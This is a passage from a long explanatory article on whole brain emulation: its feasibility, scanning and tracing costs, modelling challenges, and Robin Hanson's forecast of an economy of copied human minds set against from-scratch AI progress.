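# Whole brain emulation as a route to human-level minds, and Robin Hanson's economy of competing emulations

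## Brain emulations and the scenario Hanson built on them

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. Nobody has built one of a human brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail, constructing a software model from the scan, and running the model on suitable hardware. The older word for the result is "upload". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, calls each running copy an "em", short for emulation.

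Hanson has argued since 1994 that such copies could arrive before anyone works out how to design a human-level mind. He also argues that they would then remake the economy, because an employer could duplicate a skilled worker for little more than the price of a computer. The first claim is mostly about neuroscience and AI research and the second is mostly about economics, so someone can be right about one and wrong about the other.

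### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell. It receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites, and when the input is strong enough it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down another fibre called the axon. A synapse is a junction where one neuron passes its signal to another. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, which is a large part of how brains learn. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

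The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, according to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 170 trillion synapses. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 300 neurons for the roundworm *C. elegans*, 140,000 for an adult fruit fly and 70 million for a mouse. Researchers have complete connectomes of the worm and the fly, but not of any mammal.

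A connectome is a wiring diagram, and running it also requires a functional model, meaning the rules for how each neuron and synapse responds to its input and changes over time. The memo treats obtaining the connectome and building the functional model as two largely independent problems, either of which would make the project fail if it stayed unsolved.

### Emulation and simulation

Brain emulation researchers distinguish between simulation and emulation, though the words are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Zanichelli and colleagues define a simulation as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. The full text, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), gives the example of a language model trained on someone's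 diary. The model can pick up the diarist's opinions and turns of phrase, but it is a simulation because nothing inside it corresponds to the diarist's neurons. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Maximilian Schons, who led the project, classes language models in general as very successful simulations of the brain.

Sandberg and Bostrom give a more formal version. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, I its input and O its output. The system follows some rule f, and its outputs depend on its state through g:

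x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if, when it starts in a closely matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f once the two systems' states are matched one-to-one. The diary model may do well on O, but it is not an emulation because its F is unrelated to f.

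No brain model could pass even the test for simulation for long if the test were applied strictly. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the starting state grow until the copy diverges from the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. The copy then does something the original might have done, which is enough for an economic argument. A client who hires the copy of a contract lawyer (Hanson's example of an emulated worker) wants a contract as good as the lawyer's, and doesn't need it to match word for word what the lawyer would have written that day.

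The phrase "at some chosen level of biological detail" hides a harder problem, since nobody knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues set a floor, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". It has five requirements:

- The model covers approximately all of the brain's neurons. For a "whole brain" the authors ask for at least 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, though *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* also exists in a version that asks for 90% of neurons.
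- Its wiring follows an accurate connectome at the level of single synapses. Statistical guesses about which cells tend to connect don't count.
- It represents the diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least "point neurons", which add up their inputs and fire at a threshold but ignore the cell's shape.
- It runs at the timescale of spikes, which means milliseconds.

These five leave out learning. A model could meet all of them with every synapse fixed at its strength on the day of the scan, and such a model would never form a lasting memory. They also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling (by dopamine, for instance) that changes how whole circuits behave. Schons uses a stricter working definition, "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds both, along with more detailed neurons, some non-neural cells and a virtual body.

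The gap matters because Hanson's workers have to learn their jobs. Of the levels of success Sandberg and Bostrom define for emulation, the one that fits his economic scenario is the "social role-fit" emulation, which can perform all the tasks of some normally human job. Separate criteria cover whether the emulation is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original, the human whose brain was scanned. Hanson can leave both questions open in his economics. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) grants that some people will doubt an upload feels anything, and bases his argument on how it acts.

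### From-scratch AI, singletons and multipolar worlds

From-scratch AI is AI that people design or train without copying a particular brain. The phrase goes back to the 1994 article, where Hanson described artificial intelligence as "the problem of designing intelligent systems from scratch". Today's language models are from-scratch AI. They learn from human writing, and their "neural networks" borrow a name from biology, but they aren't copies of any individual's brain. By contrast, people could build an emulation without understanding how thinking arises from the parts they copied. The argument that emulations will arrive first starts from this difference.

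In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. A singleton can be diverse inside, and Bostrom compares it to a liberal democracy, where people pursue their own ends under one authority.

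A multipolar world has many independent centres of power, none of which can dictate to the rest. The present world is multipolar, and it remains so in Hanson's economy of emulations.

### From Merkle's study to the 2025 report

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of brain emulation to J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells with artificial parts. The idea was common in science fiction by the 1980s. Sandberg and Bostrom credit the first careful analysis to Ralph Merkle, who wrote it at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. In *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), Merkle worked out what it would take to slice a human brain, image it with electron microscopes and trace the connections by computer. He wrote that a complete analysis of the brain's cellular connectivity was "only a few decades away", and expected the cost to drop below one billion dollars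 within ten to twenty years.

That price forecast failed. A human scan would still cost at least several billion dollars by the 2026 memo's estimates, and no laboratory has yet mapped a whole mouse brain. Merkle also left out most of the functional side, saying that a proper treatment would easily double the length of the paper.

Hanson's article appeared five years later in *Extropy*, a small futurist magazine. Sandberg and Bostrom call it the first look at the economic impact of copyable minds. It already contains most of the later scenario, including cheap copying, falling wages, rising total wealth and an "upload era" that ends when human-level AI becomes available at a competitive price.

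The 2008 roadmap came out of a two-day workshop that Sandberg and Bostrom's institute held in Oxford in 2007. It broke the engineering into three capabilities: scanning the brain, interpreting the scan to build a model, and simulating that very large model. Hanson took part in the workshop, but the participants deliberately left social and economic consequences off the agenda. Hanson (2016) worked out the economics at book length in *The Age of Em*, which takes the engineering as given. The book's stated method is to assume that emulations are cheap to make, then apply standard results from physics, economics and other social sciences, one after another, until a detailed picture of the resulting society emerges. The roadmap therefore doesn't support Hanson's economic conclusions, nor does his book show that the technology will work.

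*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-year project with more than 45 expert contributors, the first review of the field on this scale since the roadmap. Its three capabilities differ slightly from the roadmap's: recording the activity of living brains, mapping their wiring and modelling them on computers. Recording gives modellers something to check their rules against, which a scan of dead tissue can't do. The field is still tiny, and the team estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

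### The scenario as a chain of steps

In Hanson's scenario, technicians scan a human brain finely enough to record its cells and connections, and neuroscientists supply a working model of each type of cell. Computers become cheap enough that the resulting mind can earn more than it costs to run. Each further copy then costs only the hardware and starts work with the skills of a trained adult. Copies compete for jobs until pay falls close to the cost of running them. Because factories can produce workers as fast as they produce machines, the economy grows much faster than today's, doubling every few weeks by Hanson's estimate. Many firms, cities and families of copies compete throughout, and none of them gains control over the rest. Copied human minds stay in demand because the problem of designing a mind from scratch remains unsolved, with efforts less than halfway to human level when emulations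 arrive.

The claims about scanning, cell models and cheap hardware are engineering claims that experiments can test. Hanson notes that any of the three technologies could arrive last. Once all three exist, copying an emulation costs almost nothing because it is already software. The predictions of falling wages and fast growth are economic claims about what would happen if cheap, copyable workers existed, and no result from a fly brain can confirm or refute them.

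The other two steps, rivalry and the failure to solve AI design, are harder to classify. Rivalry is a political claim, and it is both a premise of the wage argument and a feature of the world that follows. Hanson concedes that strong global coordination to regulate copying could keep copies from flooding the labour market, so a singleton that disliked low wages might forbid them. The claim that AI design stays unsolved is a forecast about a different field, and most of the economics depends on it. In the 1994 article, investors pay for the first uploads because uploads are productive workers, and they are productive because no machine can do what they do. Hanson wrote there that with loyal human-level AIs to command, people would have "hardly any point in working", a point that would also apply to their copies.

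This step now looks the weakest. From-scratch AI is well ahead in late 2026. Language models already beat people at many cognitive tasks, while the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) puts a human emulation a few decades away.

The conditional analysis can still interest a reader who thinks that race is over, because much of it requires only minds that people can copy. If an employer can train one worker and run a million copies, then training is a one-time cost, the supply of labour depends on the supply of hardware, and competition pulls wages toward running costs, whether or not the worker began as a scan. Other parts of the scenario require human minds, including the predictions about which personalities would win out, how copies of one person would trust each other, and how an emulation would age and retire after a few subjective centuries.

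Hanson hasn't given up on the original scenario, and presented it again in 2026 at an event of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit (recorded as *The Age of EM*). *Why Age of Em Will Happen* argues that AI will probably improve piecemeal, with no single team inventing general intelligence in one stroke, so plenty of tasks should remain for emulations whenever they arrive. Even if emulations earned only 10% of world income soon after arriving, he thinks the book's picture would still be "pretty relevant". That condition is much easier to meet, but it still requires that, decades from now, a sizeable share of paid work be cheaper to give to a copied human than to an AI.

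## The case that a brain can be copied before a mind can be designed

Hanson took the central idea of his 1994 article from software. Suppose a firm relies on an old program that runs only on an obsolete computer. Its programmers can study what the program does and write a new one that does the same job. Or they can write an emulator, which makes a new computer behave like the old one, and move the old program across unchanged. This is a form of porting, which Hanson said people can do without understanding the software if they understand the language it was written in.

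Emulating a brain is like porting a program to a new computer, while designing AI from scratch is like rewriting the program. Neuroscientists would have to know how neurons and synapses behave, much as programmers porting software have to know the old computer's instructions, but they wouldn't have to know how a brain does a task such as drafting a contract.

The argument has four premises about brains and computers:

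1. A brain consists of small units (synapses, cells or clusters of cells), each with a limited range of internal states and limited ways of affecting the others. Neuroscientists can find a "good enough" rule for how each unit changes.
2. Technicians can take a particular brain apart and identify every unit, its state and its connections.
3. Computers will be powerful enough to run all the units together.
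4. If the units behave correctly, so will the whole brain, even if nobody understands its larger organisation.

Someone could accept all four premises and still expect AI to arrive before emulations. Hanson's claim that emulations will come first needs a fifth premise, that designing a mind is harder than copying one.

### Does the comparison with porting hold?

Hanson supports the first premise by arguing that ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local, and that brain states are stable against small disturbances. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity may matter in the brain, which would undermine the premise. Hanson called this extremely unlikely. But locality implies only that a good enough rule exists, and Hanson granted that the rule might be hard to find.

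The stability claim holds better for some brain processes than for others. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so moment-to-moment signalling seems to tolerate errors. Learning looks more delicate. The 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition points out that common antidepressants alter emotional processing, that benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and that changing one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects cognitive style. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore start out much like the original and then drift, as a person might under years of medication. Hanson expected something like this of early attempts, writing that models which got important details wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go crazy or attempt suicide.

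The analogy is imperfect because the old computer's designers knew what each instruction did and wrote it down in a manual. Researchers have to infer the rules for neurons by recording living cells, and the recordings are poor. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports that the best recording of the roundworm *C. elegans* covers about half of its 300 or so neurons, for a few minutes, in an animal that can't move. Even one simple digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable parameters. Researchers published the worm's wiring in 1986, and computers of that decade could have run a model of it, yet there is still no good emulation of a worm. Schons concludes that the main obstacle is the lack of data for setting the parameters, and that computing power is a lesser problem.

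The second premise combines an easier task, mapping which neurons connect, with a harder one, measuring the chemistry of their synapses. Electron microscopes can show the connections, but they can't show most of the chemistry because different receptor proteins look the same. Newer methods can stain several kinds of protein, but nobody knows how many kinds matter. Schons warns that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few.

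Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because no single brain is likely to yield enough data and researchers will probably combine measurements from many. A generic emulation would be a remarkable scientific instrument but a poor fit for Hanson's economy, which depends on copying the memories and skills of particular people, such as a trained lawyer. Averaging the synapses of a hundred lawyers would not produce a lawyer, just as averaging a hundred programs byte by byte would not produce a working program.

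Hardware looks less worrying. To illustrate how uploads might live, Hanson assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 instructions per second. Schons puts a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons at around 10^19 operations per second, ten thousand times more, and thinks that about 20,000 of today's graphics chips (GPUs) could supply it, though they would spend most of their time moving data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 GPUs, simulating about five minutes of biological time at 1/120th of real speed. They had to guess most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan of one researcher's brain, so the run demonstrated computing power but didn't produce a copy of anyone. Still, a large data centre can already hold a model of roughly the right size.

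The fourth premise is central to the porting argument, and early evidence favours it. A 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain reproduced part of the fly's feeding response from the wiring diagram and a simple rule for each neuron, and building it didn't first require a theory of how a fly decides to eat.

Porting a brain without understanding it becomes much harder if the port fails. If an emulated person wakes up confused, engineers have to find out which of 170 trillion synapses or many kinds of cell they got wrong, and knowing what the affected circuits are for would help a great deal. Testing on flies and mice first should catch many mistakes, but not errors in whatever is peculiar to human brains. Engineers can do without a complete theory of thought, but they may still need more high-level neuroscience than the word "porting" suggests.

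### Why Hanson expected AI to be slow

In 1994 Hanson's evidence for the fifth premise was his own impression from nine years of AI research. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, he said he had since asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI what percentage of the distance to human-level abilities they had covered in that time. They typically said 5 to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration.

If a field covers a fraction f of the distance to its goal in 20 years and keeps up the same pace, it needs another 20/f − 20 years to finish. An estimate of 10% leaves 180 years and an estimate of 5% leaves 380, which Hanson rounds to two to four centuries. He thought the technologies for emulation would plausibly be ready within about one century, so on these figures emulation would come first by roughly a century or more.

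The survey was small and informal. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, lists around fifteen experts whom Hanson asked in social settings from 2012 to 2017. Their answers varied widely by subfield. One researcher put progress on human-understandable explanation below 0.5%, while another put natural language processing at 20%. A third said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) had passed human level 20 years earlier. Of the nine who commented on the pace, four thought it was speeding up, three steady and two slowing down.

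The estimate depends heavily on whether progress speeds up. Suppose a field has covered 5% of the distance to human level in the past 20 years, and each 20-year stretch covers twice as much as the one before. The next three stretches cover 10%, 20% and 40%, which brings the total to 75%, and the last quarter takes about six more years. Human level is then about 66 years away, instead of the 380 years it would take at a constant pace.

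AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) compared Hanson's survey with 107 answers from a larger 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Assuming a constant pace of progress, the median time from 2020 to human-level AI (HLAI) was 372 years based on Hanson's survey and 36 years based on the larger one.

Part of the gap comes from whom Hanson asked. Only eight people in the 2016 survey had worked in their subfield for 20 years or more. Their answers implied a median of 142 years, compared with 24 for people with less than ten years in theirs. Newcomers may overrate recent work, or most of the progress may have been recent, in which case a 20-year average hides it. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, also suggested that Hanson may have happened on slow subfields or on researchers who were hard to impress.

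Straight-line extrapolation did badly for language processing, the subfield that turned out to matter most. The 20% answer, given in 2013, implies human-level language processing in about 2093. Another researcher answered 10% in 2016, which implies about 2196, although he added that progress was accelerating. Within a decade of each answer, language models were writing fluent essays and working programs.

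### The claim that brain software is unusually well integrated

Hanson's second reason doesn't depend on surveys. His essay *How Does Brain Code Differ?* starts from two ways of keeping software manageable. Abstraction replaces many similar routines with a few general ones. Modularity limits how much each part depends on the others, so that a change to one part doesn't force changes elsewhere.

Human programmers have plenty of computer memory, so when existing code won't do, they write new code from scratch. The result tends to be modular but badly organised. It also "rots", meaning that each adaptation makes the next one harder, until someone rewrites the whole thing. Evolution couldn't start from scratch, because brain tissue takes up scarce space and energy, and a brain's software isn't separate from its hardware. Adding an ability meant growing more brain, deleting something old or organising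 what was already there more efficiently. Hanson argues that eons of this produced code that is less modular than ours but much better integrated. He therefore expects human-like minds to keep the jobs that involve weighing many considerations at once, while artificial code handles the details.

This argument explains well why nobody has programmed a mind by hand, but it is much less convincing about trained AI. Hanson mentioned in passing that "a few parts" of artificial code come from the statistical analysis of large datasets, and that small category has since become the main form of AI. A language model resembles his description of a brain more than his description of software. Its developers usually fix the number of parameters in advance, and training has to fit everything the model learns into them. The resulting network is densely interconnected and doesn't divide neatly into parts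 that work alone.

Training also removes the contrast the 1994 argument relied on. Hanson compared porting a mind with programming one directly, which would have required an understanding of intelligence that nobody had. Language model developers don't have that understanding either. They choose a network and a learning procedure, supply an enormous amount of text, and get abilities they can't fully explain. Hanson may well be right that copying a mind needs little understanding, but building one from scratch has turned out to need less than he assumed, and text is far easier to collect than recordings of living neurons.

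### From 5% to 80%

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson guessed that his analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 5% without assuming they did. In 2019 he raised the second figure to an 80% chance that the book would be a useful guide, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

Hanson claims, roughly, that within the first D doublings of the economy after emulations become as cheap as the median human worker, there will be a period when more than X% of world income is spent on emulations' work. He claims his book will be a useful guide during that period. He left D and X open.

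The period this claim covers starts only when cheap emulations exist. If they take 300 years to arrive, the bet can't be settled before then, and if they never arrive, it will never be settled. The claim could hold even if advanced AI comes first, as long as emulations find enough paid work when they arrive. The jump from 5% to 80% is therefore not an increase in Hanson's confidence that emulations will arrive before advanced AI.

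Hanson's reasons were about competition for jobs. Computers have been gaining on people partly because chips improve quickly and brains don't. Emulations would run on the same chips, so they would avoid that disadvantage and could win back some of the work humans had lost. Mental work is also very varied, and old technologies tend to survive where uses are varied. Builders still use wood, for example, long after steel replaced it in many structures. Hanson contrasts this with asphalt, which carries most road traffic because one simple improvement works nearly everywhere. His 80% figure assumes that AI will be more like steel than asphalt and will improve piecemeal.

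Emulations and AI can run on the same chips, but this matters less than it seems, because one may need far more computing power than the other. If an emulated lawyer needs a thousand times the computing power of an AI that drafts the same contract, being able to rent the same machines does not make the lawyer competitive.

### Emulation forecasts against AI progress

Schons found brain emulation absurd in 2023. A year of research and new methods for imaging brain tissue and automatically tracing neurons changed his mind. He now thinks an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or young zebrafish could arrive within three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and the first human one by the late 2040s. He calls these estimates optimistic and says the human date could easily slip by another 20 to 50 years. That date is for a generic human brain,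 and he gives none for the further step of preserving a particular person's memories and personality.

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than researchers had estimated in 2022. Schons's estimate for a human emulation is about the same date, but comparing the two makes emulation look more competitive than it is. An AI that beats people at most office work would already take most of the jobs Hanson had in mind for his copies, and it could arrive long before one that beats people at everything.

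Expected timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly human-level AI across the board, then shortened again. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, many experts suddenly began predicting in early 2026, after a year of scepticism, that an intelligence explosion was imminent. By late 2026 AI was proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for years. In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes how the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a quantum conjecture, and says such results are quickly becoming unremarkable. Clark isn't a neutral observer, but that doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

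The most advanced emulation of a whole animal in 2026 was of a roundworm. It reproduces basic crawling movements, and it can't learn.

Some of what Hanson expected has held up. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites AI's continuing struggle to run a business as evidence, alongside a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI. Running a business is the kind of broad, tangled job that Hanson thought would suit brains best. But emulations would benefit only if AI kept struggling with such jobs for at least another two decades, and probably much longer.

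Even if AI speeds up work on emulation, both Schons and the 2026 memo expect a human emulation to come after AGI. Schons doubts that AI would help a great deal, because the work has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. The 2026 memo is more optimistic about what a superintelligent AI could do, but it still allows at least six months from the arrival of AGI to a human emulation, and more realistically over a year, because neurons take months to grow in a dish and a brain takes weeks to prepare for imaging.

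### What Hanson has said since 2023

Hanson has shortened his timelines for human-level AI less than most people in the field. In a 2019 interview, he said it was at least a century away and perhaps several, according to the summary in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*. His episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution covered how emulations compare with language models and the prospect of full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years. Liron Shapira, who debated him in July 2024, wrote in a comment on *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that Hanson seemed to think human-level AI was 50 years or more away.

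Hanson has also become less specific about what will replace human workers. In 2023 he wrote that the next great economic transition would most likely bring an economy dominated by AI, which might consist of emulations or of something "more alien". *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Shapira's reply, quotes this passage along with Hanson's main reason for staying calm about chatbots. Hanson observes that impressive demonstrations have set off fears of full automation about every three decades since the 1930s, and that the fears were wrong each time.

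That record is a fair reason to be cautious about any single demonstration. It is weak evidence about which technology will come first, because none of the earlier machines could write an essay or prove a new theorem. The same caution would apply to emulation, whose enthusiasts, including Merkle, have also predicted it too early.

### What could still reverse the order

A long halt to AI development is the most obvious way for emulation to come first. The 2026 memo gives about a 1% chance that governments coordinate on a global moratorium and that emulations would also be useful for safety during it, which its author acknowledges is a rough guess. The chance of a moratorium alone would be higher.

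The halt would have to outlast the emulation project. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, it survives for T months with probability e^(−hT). In the memo's scenario, AI is already good enough to help build emulations in about 12 months. A halt with an expected length of one year would then have a 37% chance of lasting long enough.

If the halt came sooner, before AI could transform brain research, emulation would need about 20 years even on Schons's optimistic schedule. A halt with an expected length of one year would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of lasting that long. For emulation to have even odds of arriving before the halt ended, the expected length would have to be about 29 years. Governments would also have to write the rules carefully, because enforcing a halt by restricting large clusters of AI chips would also restrict the machines that a human emulation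 needs.

More money could also speed up emulation. AI receives hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while funding specifically for whole brain emulation is probably in the low tens of millions. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI's would bring emulation forward meaningfully, but nobody is likely to provide it before AGI arrives.

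## From a preserved brain to a running model

More money for emulation would mostly buy microscopes, recordings of living neurons, and the labour of people who correct computer-drawn maps of neurons. To copy a particular brain, such as that of the contract lawyer in Hanson's example, technicians would follow the 2008 roadmap's three stages of scanning, interpretation and simulation. They would scan the brain by preserving it, cutting or swelling it, and taking pictures. To interpret the scan, researchers would trace the neurons, correct the mistakes, and work out how each cell and synapse behaves. They would then run the finished model with some kind of body attached, so that it has something to see and something to move.

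### Preserving and cutting the brain

Preservation should keep a living brain's fine structure in place after it dies. In animal work, technicians pump chemical fixatives through the blood vessels as the animal dies, then remove the brain. Fixation stops all electrical activity, so researchers have to record any neural activity beforehand. They would get very little from a human volunteer. The best probes used during brain surgery have followed about 100 neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

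Chemicals soak into tissue slowly, so technicians next cut the brain into slabs. Slabs about 1 mm thick work reliably, but clean cuts get harder as brains get bigger. A computer later has to follow each axon from slab to slab, and a single millimetre of axon can pass through 50,000 images. The thinnest axons are only about 50 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) wide, so damage from cutting makes them harder to trace.

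### Electron beams or swollen tissue

Imaging turns the slabs into a picture made of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. Researchers want voxels 10 to 20 nm across so that they can follow thin axons and spot synapses.

Electron microscopy can resolve details of that size directly. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into layers usually tens of nanometres thick, and scan each layer with an electron beam. Light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nm, so expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue first. Technicians embed it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the molecules apart. After a 16-fold expansion, two points that started 20 nm apart are 320 nm apart, and a light microscope can separate them. Expanding the tissue 16-fold in each direction increases its volume 4,096-fold, so a 1.2-litre human brain would become about five cubic metres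 of gel.

The table uses figures from the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The expansion column is for LICONN, a method that its developers tested on mouse tissue.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (LICONN) |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Below 10 nm within a layer, 5 to 100 nm in depth | About 20 nm sideways, 50 nm in depth |
| Speed of one microscope | 100 to 200 million voxels per second | 17 million voxels per second |
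| Molecular information | Very little | Several proteins, in the same sample as the wiring |
| Mouse brain | 80 microscope-years | 370 microscope-years |
| Human brain | 190,000 microscope-years | 890,000 microscope-years |

The last two rows come from simple arithmetic. A mouse brain of 500 mm³ contains 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nm. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller beams and image up to 2 × 10^8 voxels per second, allowing for downtime. One machine would need 2.5 × 10^9 seconds, or about 80 years, and twenty machines would need four years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger and would take proportionally longer. LICONN imaged 0.001 mm³ in six and a half hours, a rate of about 1.3 mm³ a year.

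To scan the lawyer's brain in five years, a laboratory would need 38,000 of the electron microscopes. Each costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. The total would be between $38 billion and $760 billion.

Expansion could become much cheaper, because LICONN is slow mainly due to the ordinary microscope its developers used. A newer light microscope called ExA-SPIM costs $175,000 to $250,000 and images 946 million voxels per second, 56 times as many as LICONN's microscope. So far its developers have used it on tissue expanded only three- or fourfold, which leaves the images far too blurry for tracing. If someone could image LICONN's samples at ExA-SPIM's speed, a human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years. A laboratory could finish in five years with 3,200 microscopes costing less than $1 billion in total, not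 counting staff, chemicals and storage. Each extra round of staining would require imaging the tissue again.

It is far from certain that LICONN can scale to a whole brain. Its sample was two millionths of a mouse brain, and gels can swell unevenly over large volumes, which distorts the image.

The better reason to prefer expansion is that it can reveal the brain's chemistry. LICONN's developers could tell synapses that excite the next neuron from synapses that inhibit it. They could also find gap junctions, direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes often miss. Related methods have located more than 20 different proteins in one sample. An emulation needs some of this information, which electron microscopes can't supply, so even a cheap electron scan of the lawyer might be useless.

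With either method, an uncompressed scan of a human brain at 10 nm would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The world's total digital storage in 2025 was around 16 zettabytes. Software can already compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would cut the scan to about 20 exabytes, enough to fill several large data centres.

### Tracing neurons and correcting the errors

Software aligns the images, and neural networks then trace each neuron and mark its synapses. The resulting draft connectome contains two kinds of error. A split breaks one neuron into pieces, while a merge joins two neurons into one. A single merge can assign a neuron thousands of synapses that belong to its neighbour.

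People then have to find and fix these errors, a job called proofreading. Proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, according to Schons, but a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion.

Two newer methods aim to reduce this cost. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, was trained on thousands of corrected neuron reconstructions to recognise realistic shapes, and it rejects joins that would produce implausible ones. It increased proofreading speed 84-fold on high-quality images. The non-profit E11 Bio instead gives each neuron its own combination of marker proteins, a "barcode" that lets software recognise the same cell on both sides of a gap. In mouse tissue this made automatic tracing eight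 times more accurate.

Barcodes are poorly suited to Hanson's scenario. E11 Bio delivers them with viruses that have to infect living neurons, so the lawyer would need gene therapy throughout the brain before the scan. A leading virus for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells.

PATHFINDER would transform a mouse project but wouldn't be enough for a human one. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or $74 million at $10 an hour. At the same rates, a human brain would take 18 billion hours, or about $180 billion. Software would have to do nearly all of the remaining work, and many experts expect it to do so within years.

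### The fall in cost per neuron

The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, including preparation, imaging, tracing and proofreading. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall. This trend is a slightly optimistic guide to costs for mammals, whose neurons are much harder to trace. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for rodents.

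For a complete connectome to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to drop to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human. The cost per neuron fell 165-fold in about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, going from $100 to one cent would take another 70 years. The pace probably won't stay the same, since a single tool like PATHFINDER can cut the cost as much as decades of the old trend would, but one cent per neuron is still very far off.

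If proofreading becomes essentially automatic, as Schons assumes, the first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and the first human one about $100 billion. Later human scans would cost tens of billions each, because the microscopes would already be paid for.

Such prices would limit how many people anyone could scan, so Hanson's economy would start with very few originals. They wouldn't rule it out, though, because a $20 billion scan spread over a million working copies comes to $20,000 per copy.

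### Why wiring is not enough

Suppose the laboratory has a perfect connectome of the lawyer's brain. To run it, researchers must give every neuron and synapse a set of numbers, such as how easily the neuron fires and how strongly the synapse affects the next cell. Estimating these numbers from the wiring, any molecular labels, and recordings of living neurons is the weakest step in the pipeline.

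Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons in the roundworm's head one at a time while filming the rest, and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't go where the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they have no synapse with. Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on brain emulation at MIT, argues in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that besides the wiring, modellers need the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

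Recordings also have a problem, because different model settings can fit the same data. A model with strong synapses and sluggish neurons may produce the same activity as one with weak synapses and excitable neurons, yet the two would behave differently under new conditions, such as a drug or an unfamiliar task. Experimenters can often tell them apart by switching individual neurons on or off and watching the effects, as Randi's group did. But nobody can do that across a mammal's brain, where scattered light hides individual cells more than about 1.5 mm below the surface.

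For the lawyer, then, researchers would have to infer most of the numbers from structure. There is some evidence that this can work. Holler and colleagues (2021) measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then looked at the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicted its strength. The study covered one property in one region, whereas an emulation would need similar relationships for many properties across the whole brain.

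### From milliseconds to days

A functional model has to reproduce the brain's behavior over very different lengths of time, and longer periods are harder to model.

Over milliseconds, the simplest common model is a point neuron that works like a leaky container of charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

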